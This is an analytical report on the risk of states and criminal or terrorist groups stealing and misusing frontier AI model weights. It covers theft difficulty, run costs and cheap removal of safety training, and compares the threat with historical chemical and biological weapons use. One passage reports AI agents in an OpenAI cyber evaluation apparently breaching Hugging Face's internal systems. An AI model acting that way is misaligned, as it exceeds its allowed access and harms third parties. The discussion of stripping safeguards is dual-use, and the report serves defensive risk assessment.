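# States and non-state groups as misusers of stolen frontier AI models

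## What a stolen model gives its holder, and who could steal and run one

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts by training the model on text, images and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Many leading developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

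The harm from stealing a closed model's weights would depend on who ended up with them. The holder might be a government, a criminal gang, a terrorist group, a lone individual or a state-criminal hybrid, meaning hackers who work for a government or under its protection and also steal for money. These holders want different things and fear different punishments. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay on thieves' motives, sets weaker attackers aside because states "would be worse and scarier". The rival claim is that keeping weights from small groups prevents more misuse than keeping them from states, since states already have other weapons and more to lose by using them. Testing these claims requires knowing what a stolen model is good for and how hard it is to get and run.

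### What the thief gets, and what stays behind

A thief gets a trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. According to the report, a thief needs only two other things to use stolen weights: the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which an engineer might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At half a cent, $1,000 would pay for 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. RAND's figure presumably reflects a large, busy data centre, and a thief whose machines sat idle half the day would pay more per word.

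Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't get most of the developer's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats training techniques and design knowledge as a separate asset that needs its own protection, though it notes that weights can reveal some of this knowledge. It also reports that the computing power needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival could match the stolen model after two years with about an eighth of the original computing power. Because the thief has only a fixed version of the model, its advantage over what others can get shrinks from the first day.

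For misuse, the loss of safeguards matters more than the saving in money. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts and close those that look dangerous. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews several experiments, in one of which researchers reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That model dates from 2023, and the figure does not apply directly to much larger models. Still, it is so small compared with the cost of training a model that refusals cannot be relied on once the weights are stolen.

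A developer also loses the power to correct a mistake. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that while a developer still hosts a model, it can update the filters, watch how people use the model, cut off a customer or shut the system down. None of this works on a copy that someone else has downloaded. Zhang is writing about deliberate publication, but a developer is in the same or a worse position after a theft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that stolen closed weights carry the risks of open-weight models, potentially without the mitigations. The mitigations may be missing because a developer that relies on its own servers to catch bad requests has less reason to keep hazardous material out of the training data than one that plans to publish its model.

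### Who could steal the weights

RAND grades attempts to steal a model by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, based on the people, time and money behind them. A parallel scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5, grades a system's protection against these attacks. A system at SL3, for example, can likely stop an attack at OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept both scales unchanged in 2026.

| Grade | Roughly equivalent to | Budget for the operation | Who fits | Matching protection |
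|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security experience, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
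| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The grades apply to operations, so one actor can work at several grades. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A skilled criminal gang is working at OC2 when it launches indiscriminate attacks on many targets. With that caveat, a large ransomware gang (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) belongs at OC3, as would a terrorist organisation with money and trained people. Most extremist cells would fall well below that. North Korea's state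 hackers look like OC4. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, far more than any gang does.

RAND's OC3 grade includes insiders, such as a senior researcher with a grievance, who have little money but already have access. A small group that could never break in from outside might recruit or coerce an insider. RAND put insiders and criminal syndicates in the same grade because defending against either takes a comparable investment, though the particular measures only partly overlap.

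The protections become much more intrusive as the levels rise. SL1 and SL2 consist mainly of good ordinary practice, such as prompt software updates and strong authentication, and RAND warns that SL2 does not account for insiders. At SL3, the organisation keeps all copies of the weights in a few controlled places and lets staff reach them only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 calls for a network cut off from the outside world and eight independent layers of security, which RAND judged in 2024 to be "currently not possible" to achieve. RAND defines an SL5 system cautiously, as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a specification for that level, with references ranging from federal security controls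 to shielded rooms that block stray radio signals. The existence of a written standard does not mean that a data centre meets it, and each developer chooses which level to aim for.

A model's size is a defence against theft because a larger model takes longer to copy out when output speed is limited. Copying one terabyte over an ordinary business line of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If hardware limited the outflow to one megabyte per second, the same copy would take more than eleven days, during which someone might notice the theft.

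RAND based these scales on interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed closely on the lower levels but hardly at all on the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The line between small attackers and states is therefore more reliable than any estimate of what it would take to stop a determined state.

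RAND's feasibility scores also describe a single attempt, and the chance of a theft rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, ten attempts would give an 18 per cent chance of a theft and fifty would give 64 per cent. Repetition helps a state that has the resources to keep trying much more than a gang that moves on to an easier victim.

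The lower grades may now underrate small attackers, because they were set on the assumption that skill comes from people. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) with humans on offensive cyber tasks. It concluded that the systems of April 2026 make offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help, and its participants almost never solved the harder challenges. If a novice with an agent can now do what required a professional in 2024, some OC1 attackers have moved up to OC2, and perhaps further. This does not mean that a novice can now steal a model from a frontier developer, because a defended company is a much harder target than a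 set of test challenges, and developers can use the same agents for defence.

### Whether anyone has done it

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues, whose review drew on more than 100 experts, knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights. Nothing that became public by early November 2026 clearly changes that finding.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and pointed to Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when copies began to circulate online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second leak. Neither appears to have been a theft by an outside attacker, but both show that a company cannot recall weights once they have leaked, whatever the leaker's motive.

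In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its internal systems. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the intruder reached internal datasets and service credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with the public models. OpenAI reported in August that its own agents, running in a cyber evaluation, had likely carried out the attack. Nobody has reported a theft of closed weights in that case.

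The nearest thing to a weight theft came in October, at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. In the first, a known criminal group seeking money took billing details and login secrets. In the second, attackers came in through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them. The company lists datasets and "other AI-related data" among what the hackers reached. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, adds that in some cases attackers also reached partially created AI models. These were probably customers' adaptations of existing models, and no account describes them as frontier weights. Notably,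 criminals got this far, and the second time they did it through a supplier, without having to defeat a frontier developer's own defences.

The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, particularly where states are concerned. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state would also have reason to keep quiet about a stolen model. Banerjee points out that a developer could train a secret trigger phrase into its model, then enter the phrase into any suspicious service to check whether it was running a stolen copy. That test could expose a thief who sold public access to the model, but an intelligence agency that used it in secret would run almost no such risk. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report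 that the experts they consulted consistently described states as actively targeting American AI capabilities. This does not show that any state has succeeded, but it is another reason not to assume that none has.

### Running the model is a separate hurdle

Someone who has the weights still needs hardware to run the model, and the weights take up a terabyte or more. Closed developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so this estimate uses an open-weight one. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, has a published size of 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,050 gigabytes. AI models run on accelerators, specialised chips with their own fast memory, and a common type has 80 gigabytes.

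1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, so at least 14 accelerators

Fourteen accelerators would hold the weights and leave only 70 gigabytes for everything else, including the working memory each conversation uses. Servers usually carry eight accelerators, so a realistic minimum is two servers, or sixteen accelerators in total.

Prices change quickly and vary between sellers. At illustrative prices of $3 an hour to rent one accelerator and $30,000 to buy one, sixteen would cost $48 an hour to rent, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. Buying them would cost $480,000, plus servers, networking and power. Zhang's classification of attackers by their resources similarly puts a dedicated cluster for fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a model) in the $50,000 to $1 million band.

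At those prices, the $1,000 that RAND budgets for a theft by an OC1 attacker would rent the sixteen accelerators for about 21 hours. The $10,000 budget at OC2 would rent them for nearly nine days, and the $1 million at OC3 would rent them for more than two years or buy two sets outright. Many actors who could never steal a model could therefore afford to run one copy. For a small group, the theft is the hard part, so getting a copy second-hand, through a leak, a sale or a sympathetic insider, would remove most of the difficulty.

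The answer does not depend much on the assumptions. Engineers can compress weights to half a byte per parameter with some loss of quality, which would shrink this model to 525 gigabytes and let it run on a single server of eight accelerators. A model of 5 trillion parameters at one byte each would need 63 accelerators, or eight full servers. Those would cost about $1.9 million to buy at the assumed price but only $192 an hour to rent, which a successful extortion gang could pay for a long time.

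A holder with a plausible business name and a working means of payment could rent sixteen accelerators without looking strange, because university laboratories and small companies rent that many all the time. A cloud provider that checked its customers carefully might still catch a group already under sanctions or surveillance. Criminals could also run their work on other people's machines, as the intruders at Fireworks did with their unauthorised workload. A state with its own data centres needs nobody's permission. A small group may have more trouble finding the skill than the money, because spreading an unfamiliar model over two servers and keeping it running takes a competent engineer.

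Governments can run a stolen model on a much larger scale than non-state groups can. One installation can answer many requests at once, which would be ample for a few people planning a single attack. A government that wanted to read a whole population's messages or run thousands of hacking agents simultaneously would need far more. A thousand installations would require 16,000 accelerators, which would cost $480 million at the assumed price. Hardly any non-state group could raise that much money, and none could hide the buildings that housed the accelerators.

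### Three harms and five questions

This report considers three kinds of harm. A mass-casualty attack is intended to kill large numbers of people, such as with chemical or biological weapons, though studies differ on how many. Cybercrime here means breaking into computers or deceiving their users for money, through theft, fraud or extortion. Destabilization means attempting to weaken another country's government, elections or public order through covert propaganda, sabotage or disruption of essential services. States usually prefer to do this through grey-zone action, which they keep below the level that would provoke a military response. The categories can overlap (ransomware in a hospital can kill), so this report classifies cases by the attacker's aim.

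For every holder and each harm, the same five questions apply:

1. Can it get the weights?
2. Can it run them?
3. Would it attempt the harm?
4. Would the attempt succeed?
5. Could it have done the same without the theft?

People easily forget to consider what the holder of a stolen model could do without it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person or group can do with a model than with the other means they have. A military with a working nerve-agent programme learns little about nerve agents from a chatbot. A criminal who can download a free open-weight model that is good enough for fraud gains only the difference between that model and the stolen one.

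Put together, the questions give a rough formula for the harm that a theft adds:

added harm = P(gets the weights) × P(can run them) × P(attempts the harm) × [P(succeeds with the model) − P(succeeds without it)] × size of the harm

Because the terms multiply, a holder who scores high on four of them and near zero on the fifth adds almost nothing to the risk. The ranking of holders can also flip easily, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of getting the weights, is certain to be able to run them, has a 1 per cent chance of attempting mass murder, and would gain 10 percentage points in its odds of success. A terrorist group has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting the weights, a 50 per cent chance of being able to run them, an 80 per cent chance of attempting the attack, and the same gain. The products are 0.0003 for the state and 0.0002 for the group,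 so the state is the greater danger. If a leak doubles the group's chance of getting a copy, its figure rises to 0.0004 and the group becomes the greater danger. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and historical evidence can at best narrow the estimates.

The formula also assumes that willingness to attack is fixed, but someone who would otherwise never have tried might do so if a model made an attack look easy. And it treats each holder separately, although a thief can pass on a copy. Banerjee doubts that a state would publish stolen weights, since admitting the theft would harm its diplomatic relations, or that selling them would bring in much money. A criminal or an activist has less reason to be careful about sharing them.

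The third question, whether a holder would attempt the harm, depends partly on deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the actor expect a punishment that outweighs the gain. (Denial, by contrast, means preventing the actor from obtaining the weights at all.) Deterrence needs attribution, which means establishing who the attacker was. It also needs an attacker with something to lose, such as territory, trade or a comfortable life, and a credible threat, one that the attacker believes the other side would carry out. If any of these is missing, the threat loses most of its force. For example, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of being identified, but only a 5 per cent chance of being punished once identified, faces a less than one in twenty chance of punishment overall. A small panel of experts from industry, government and civil society, convened by Gekker and colleagues, ranked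 a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as its top priority. Such a strategy aims at the theft. Older weapons provide better evidence on whether a state that already had the model would hold back from killing with it.

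## Syria: a state that used chemical weapons under threat of punishment

Syria's government kept killing its own citizens with chemical weapons for years after the United States threatened to punish it for doing so. From 2011, President Bashar al-Assad fought a civil war against rebels who held towns and suburbs within easy range of his aircraft. His army had a chemical arsenal that included sarin, a nerve agent that paralyses the muscles used for breathing. Assad did not need to steal these weapons, so the case mostly bears on the third of the five questions, whether a state that has the means of mass killing will use them when it expects to be punished.

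### The red line and Ghouta

On 20 August 2012 US President Barack Obama told reporters that moving or using a large quantity of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line" and change his thinking about military action. He did not say what he would do. Reports of small attacks followed within months. In June 2013 his administration announced that Assad's forces had used sarin on a small scale several times. It promised the rebels more help but did not strike. Assad could reasonably have concluded that limited use would bring little punishment.

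Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Eastern and Western Ghouta, two rebel-held areas outside Damascus about 16 kilometres apart. Human Rights Watch (2013) examined witness accounts, rocket remnants and the victims' symptoms, and judged that the evidence strongly suggested government forces were responsible. Assad's government denied responsibility, and United Nations inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to name the attacker.

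Estimates of the dead differ by a factor of five. The White House gave a preliminary figure of 1,429, including at least 426 children. British intelligence said at least 350, and French intelligence counted at least 281 from videos. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2013) reported that three hospitals it supported had received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve poisoning in under three hours, and that 355 of them died. The lower numbers are minimums, because the hospital count omits people who died at home or were taken elsewhere and the video count omits deaths that weren't filmed. When Western governments cited the hospital figures while blaming Assad, MSF objected that its data could show mass poisoning but not who had caused it.

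### What the threat of force won

Obama announced on 31 August that he had decided to strike Syria but would first ask Congress for approval, which he seemed likely to lose. The British parliament had already voted against taking part. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would surrender its chemical weapons, and on 14 September Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans making, holding or using them. Syria joined to ward off airstrikes, according to the Associated Press article *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that members comply with the treaty.

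Strictly speaking, this was compellence, a threat meant to make someone act, rather than deterrence. As compellence, it achieved a great deal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the declared chemicals taken abroad have since been destroyed, along with all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Airstrikes would have achieved less, because bombing a chemical store tends to scatter some of its contents and miss the rest.

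Syria's disarmament was weak because it relied on a list that Syria wrote itself. The OPCW has found gaps and contradictions in the list for twelve years and still does not accept it as complete. Inspectors could at least look for bombs, factories and chemical residues. A government that agreed to give up a stolen AI model could hand over one copy and keep another on a drive in a safe, leaving inspectors far less to look for.

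### Chlorine, sarin and two rounds of airstrikes

After 2013 Assad's forces turned mainly to chlorine. It is much less deadly than sarin, and because it has many industrial uses, the treaty lets states keep it but forbids them to use it as a weapon. Helicopters dropped it in pressurised cylinders. The OPCW (2026) concluded that an air force helicopter dropped at least one cylinder at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, which burst near a hospital housed in caves, injured 35 people whom investigators could name and affected dozens more.

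Sarin attacks resumed in 2017. Al-Bab (2020) quotes OPCW investigators on three attacks on Ltamenah within a week that March: a sarin bomb that affected at least 16 people, a chlorine cylinder that fell through a hospital roof and affected at least 30, and a second sarin bomb that affected at least 60. The aircraft that dropped the second sarin bomb had taken off from Shayrat airbase. On 4 April, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat.

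Chlorine attacks resumed within a year. On 7 April 2018, exactly a year after the missile strike, a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma, a besieged town in Eastern Ghouta. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that the attack killed 43 people whom the OPCW could name. A week later, American, British and French forces bombed three sites linked to the chemical programme. By then the rebels in Douma had agreed to leave, so Assad gained the town, and the strikes damaged only those three sites.

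International investigators have attributed to Assad's forces ten chemical attacks that took place after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A joint UN-OPCW team attributed three chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed that team's renewal in 2017, and OPCW members then set up a new one, which attributed six more. Two of the ten attacks led to retaliatory airstrikes. The real rate of punishment was probably lower than one in five, because the new team chose its cases partly for their severity and the available evidence. Both punished attacks killed dozens of people and produced images seen around the world. In practice, the threshold for airstrikes lay somewhere between a cylinder attack that injured 35 people and an attack that killed 43.

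The new team has published five reports, one of them on an attack by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of Syria and Iraq.

| Attack | Agent | Held responsible | Report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin, chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2020 | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
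| Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | Mustard gas | Islamic State | February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian air force | January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The delays reflect how much work it takes to convince outsiders. For Kafr Zeita alone, the investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and had laboratories test corrosion inside the cylinder to check whether someone had staged the scene. Even then, they claimed only "reasonable grounds", which is the usual standard for international fact-finding but lower than a criminal court would require. Assad's government dismissed such findings. After the Saraqib report, it said it "categorically denies" ever using poison gas, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical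 Weapons in 2018*.

The United States and its allies struck within days on their own intelligence, years before the OPCW reported on Douma. In the other eight cases, their lack of will to act protected Assad, rather than slow attribution. The diplomatic penalties were even weaker. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organisation, which changed nothing while Assad was in power.

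It is hard to tell whether the 2018 strikes finally deterred Assad. None of the five reports concerns an attack after Douma, although the United States accused Syria of one more chlorine attack in May 2019. Assad may have feared a third, heavier strike, but by the summer of 2018 he had also retaken most of the besieged areas where gas had been useful to him. No attack after 2013 matched the scale of Ghouta, but that may also be because he had given up most of his chemicals. The 2013 threat probably saved lives more through denial, by taking most of the stock away, than by making Assad afraid to use what he had left.

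### What inspectors have found since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Tests on rusting barrels buried elsewhere found two chemical warfare agents. UN Geneva (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the finds "a momentous discovery".

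The Syrian mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs of the kind dropped on Ltamenah and 25 munitions of the kind fired at Eastern Ghouta, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). The mission also announced the detention of 18 people, including senior officers and former weapons scientists. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records Nakamitsu telling the Security Council that Syria declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents in June. The bombs and rockets due for destruction were empty, so they show that Assad kept the means to deliver sarin but don't prove that he kept a large stock of it.

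In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical weapons destroyed under OPCW supervision in Syria since 2014. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) adds that in early November an OPCW team identified what it believes is equipment for making or using such weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's envoy to the OPCW doubts a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that the OPCW is short of money because member states, above all the United States, have paid late, and that its director-general has warned it may have to cut back its work in Syria.

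A government that holds back from using a weapon can still lose control of it. Syria's army is investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Israel bombed Syrian chemical sites soon after Assad fell, and its foreign minister said the aim was to keep the weapons away from "radicals". A state could also lose control of a stolen model, which an official could carry out of a collapsing ministry much more easily than a gas cylinder.

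### Iraq, the Second World War and Russia

Saddam Hussein's Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983 to 1988. UN experts confirmed the attacks as early as 1984. The Security Council issued statements, and several Western governments kept supporting Iraq because they feared an Iranian victory more than its chemical attacks. Iran had little or no chemical capability for most of the war. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing a number usually estimated at 3,200 to 5,000 people.

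Three years later, Saddam faced a nuclear-armed coalition led by the United States, which warned him that using chemical weapons would bring a devastating response. He didn't use them. Then, in March 1991, his helicopters dropped sarin bombs on Shia rebels around Karbala, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. The two cases differed in more than the strength of the opponent, since the coalition's ground war lasted four days and left Iraqi commanders little time to prepare a chemical attack. Still, the comparison is unusually close because the same ruler made both choices within weeks.

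Neither side used gas on any scale on the battlefields of Europe between 1939 and 1945, although both had plenty of it. Germany had made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies knew nothing about, but its experts suspected that the Allies had something similar. Churchill promised in 1942 to answer a German gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on German cities. Italy had used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, both against armies that could not respond in kind. Germany also used gas to murder millions of defenceless people in its camps.

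Russia's record consists of poisonings and small doses on the battlefield. In 2018 someone smeared a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. He survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to him, later died from the same poison. Britain and its allies expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal. In 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain and four other European governments said that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia denies all of these accusations.

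The United States said in 2024 that Russian forces in Ukraine had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and Dutch and German intelligence said in July 2025 that such use had become widespread. The Dutch linked at least three deaths to it. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not identify who had used the CS, and the claim about chloropicrin relies on statements by governments that support Ukraine. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the director-general expressed worry about "the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use globally".

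### Whom states are willing to gas

These cases suggest that states use chemical weapons either covertly or against people who can't answer in kind. The Syrian rebels, the Kurds, the Ethiopians, the Chinese, and the Iranians for most of their war with Iraq couldn't answer in kind. The Salisbury poisoning was covert, and although Britain has nuclear weapons, it was never going to use them in response. Ukraine partly fits both descriptions.

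A pattern with an "or" in it is easy to satisfy, so it should be tested against possible counterexamples. The First World War is one. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, Britain replied with gas in September, and both sides kept using gas until 1918 even though each could retaliate in kind. Since the Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war in 1925, every known case of large-scale use has fit the pattern. But strong states have also fought many weak enemies without gassing them, so a defenceless enemy makes use possible without making it likely.

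A state's willingness to attempt mass murder with a stolen AI model would therefore vary with its target and circumstances. The 1 per cent in the first section's invented example might be far too high for an attack on a nuclear power and far too low for a dictator fighting rebels in his capital's suburbs. That dictator may not need the model either, since Assad was limited after 2013 by his remaining stock of chemical weapons and the risk of airstrikes.

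### Fear of retaliation and the taboo

Why do states hold back at all? One answer is fear of being hit back, with gas or with something worse. It accounts well for Europe in the Second World War and for the contrast between Saddam's choices in early 1991. It does much less well with the Pacific in 1945. Japan could no longer do much to American cities or troops with gas, and American planners considered using it against the dug-in defenders of Iwo Jima, but Roosevelt refused. Germany in the spring of 1945 is awkward as well. Its leaders had nerve agents in quantity and almost nothing left to protect, yet they never used them in battle. (Their transport was collapsing, and some commanders may have been thinking about their own trials, so this case is weaker than the Pacific one.)

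The political scientist Richard Price gave the other answer in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argued that gas carries a stigma that its physical effects can't explain, since shells and bombs also kill horribly. He traced the stigma to particular events, beginning with an 1899 declaration that banned gas shells before anyone had used them in war, and thought it then shaped what armies prepared for and what leaders believed a civilised country could do. This fits Roosevelt's refusal and may also help explain why gas was a red line for Obama in a war where ordinary weapons had already killed tens of thousands.

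Price's account makes it hard to explain why Churchill told his military chiefs in 1944 that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic" and asked them to study drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it on military grounds. It is also hard to explain why Iraq faced so few consequences for gassing Iranians. Price can reply that the stigma was always tied to ideas of who counted as civilised, which would explain why Italy felt free to gas Ethiopians. That is plausible, but if the taboo lapses whenever the victims are weak or despised, we would expect nearly the same behaviour from states that only feared retaliation.

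Assad's denials don't show whether he feared airstrikes or felt the stigma of using chemical weapons, because he would have lied in either case. The limited military value of gas also explains part of the record. Gas works well against civilians in cellars but poorly against troops with masks, so armies facing modern opponents often have little use for it.

The two explanations have different implications for a state that holds a stolen model. Fear of retaliation would apply to any attack that the victim could trace and answer, while the taboo would apply only if the model helped to produce something already stigmatised, such as a nerve agent. A cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals might kill as many people as the cylinders at Douma did, but it carries no stigma as old or as strong.

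## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a state that built and did not use

The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which forbids states to develop, make or keep such weapons. A biological weapon uses a bacterium, a virus or a toxin from a living thing to cause disease. Soviet leaders held agents that could have killed far more people than the gas Assad repeatedly used on his own towns, yet nobody has shown that they ever ordered a large attack with them.

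### A weapons programme disguised as a drug company

In the early 1970s the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and did make some. According to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), its main purpose was to manage a secret project to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. The Ministry of Defence also ran its own, older institutes. Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. They worked on pathogens such as the smallpox virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague.

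President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed this was a lie. The Soviet programme's cover worked because a vaccine factory looks much like one that makes biological weapons, so satellite photographs proved little. The BWC also gave other countries no right to inspect such sites, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* points out that it still has no mechanism for inspecting its members.

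Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed work that Western intelligence services had badly underestimated. American and British inspectors toured several sites in January 1991, and Alibek left for the United States the following year. In April 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, and some of Alibek's more dramatic claims remain unverified, but Yeltsin's admission supports the core of both defectors' accounts.

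### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians repeated this account in the United States, describing 96 cases and 64 deaths. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted this, partly because the agencies' information was mostly second-hand.

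Meselson finally got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of 68 dead whose families were owed compensation, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and the names on gravestones. They also interviewed survivors and the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, asking where each person had been in early April.

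Investigators identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died and 11 survived. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients (the same number by coincidence), and 60 of these lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five patients neither lived nor worked in the strip but had attended army reserve classes there, which started on Monday 2 April. City airport records showed the wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, and hardly ever from that direction during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

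Contaminated meat can't explain a pattern of cases that follows the wind. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 on 2 April. They estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram was released; the range is wide because nobody knows exactly how many spores it takes to kill a person. They could not determine from their evidence what the staff had been doing or what went wrong. Alibek told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also claimed that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That looks far too high, since 1 to 2 per cent of workers fell ill at a factory within the strip, and even if 2 per cent of the entire city had died, the toll would have been 24,000.

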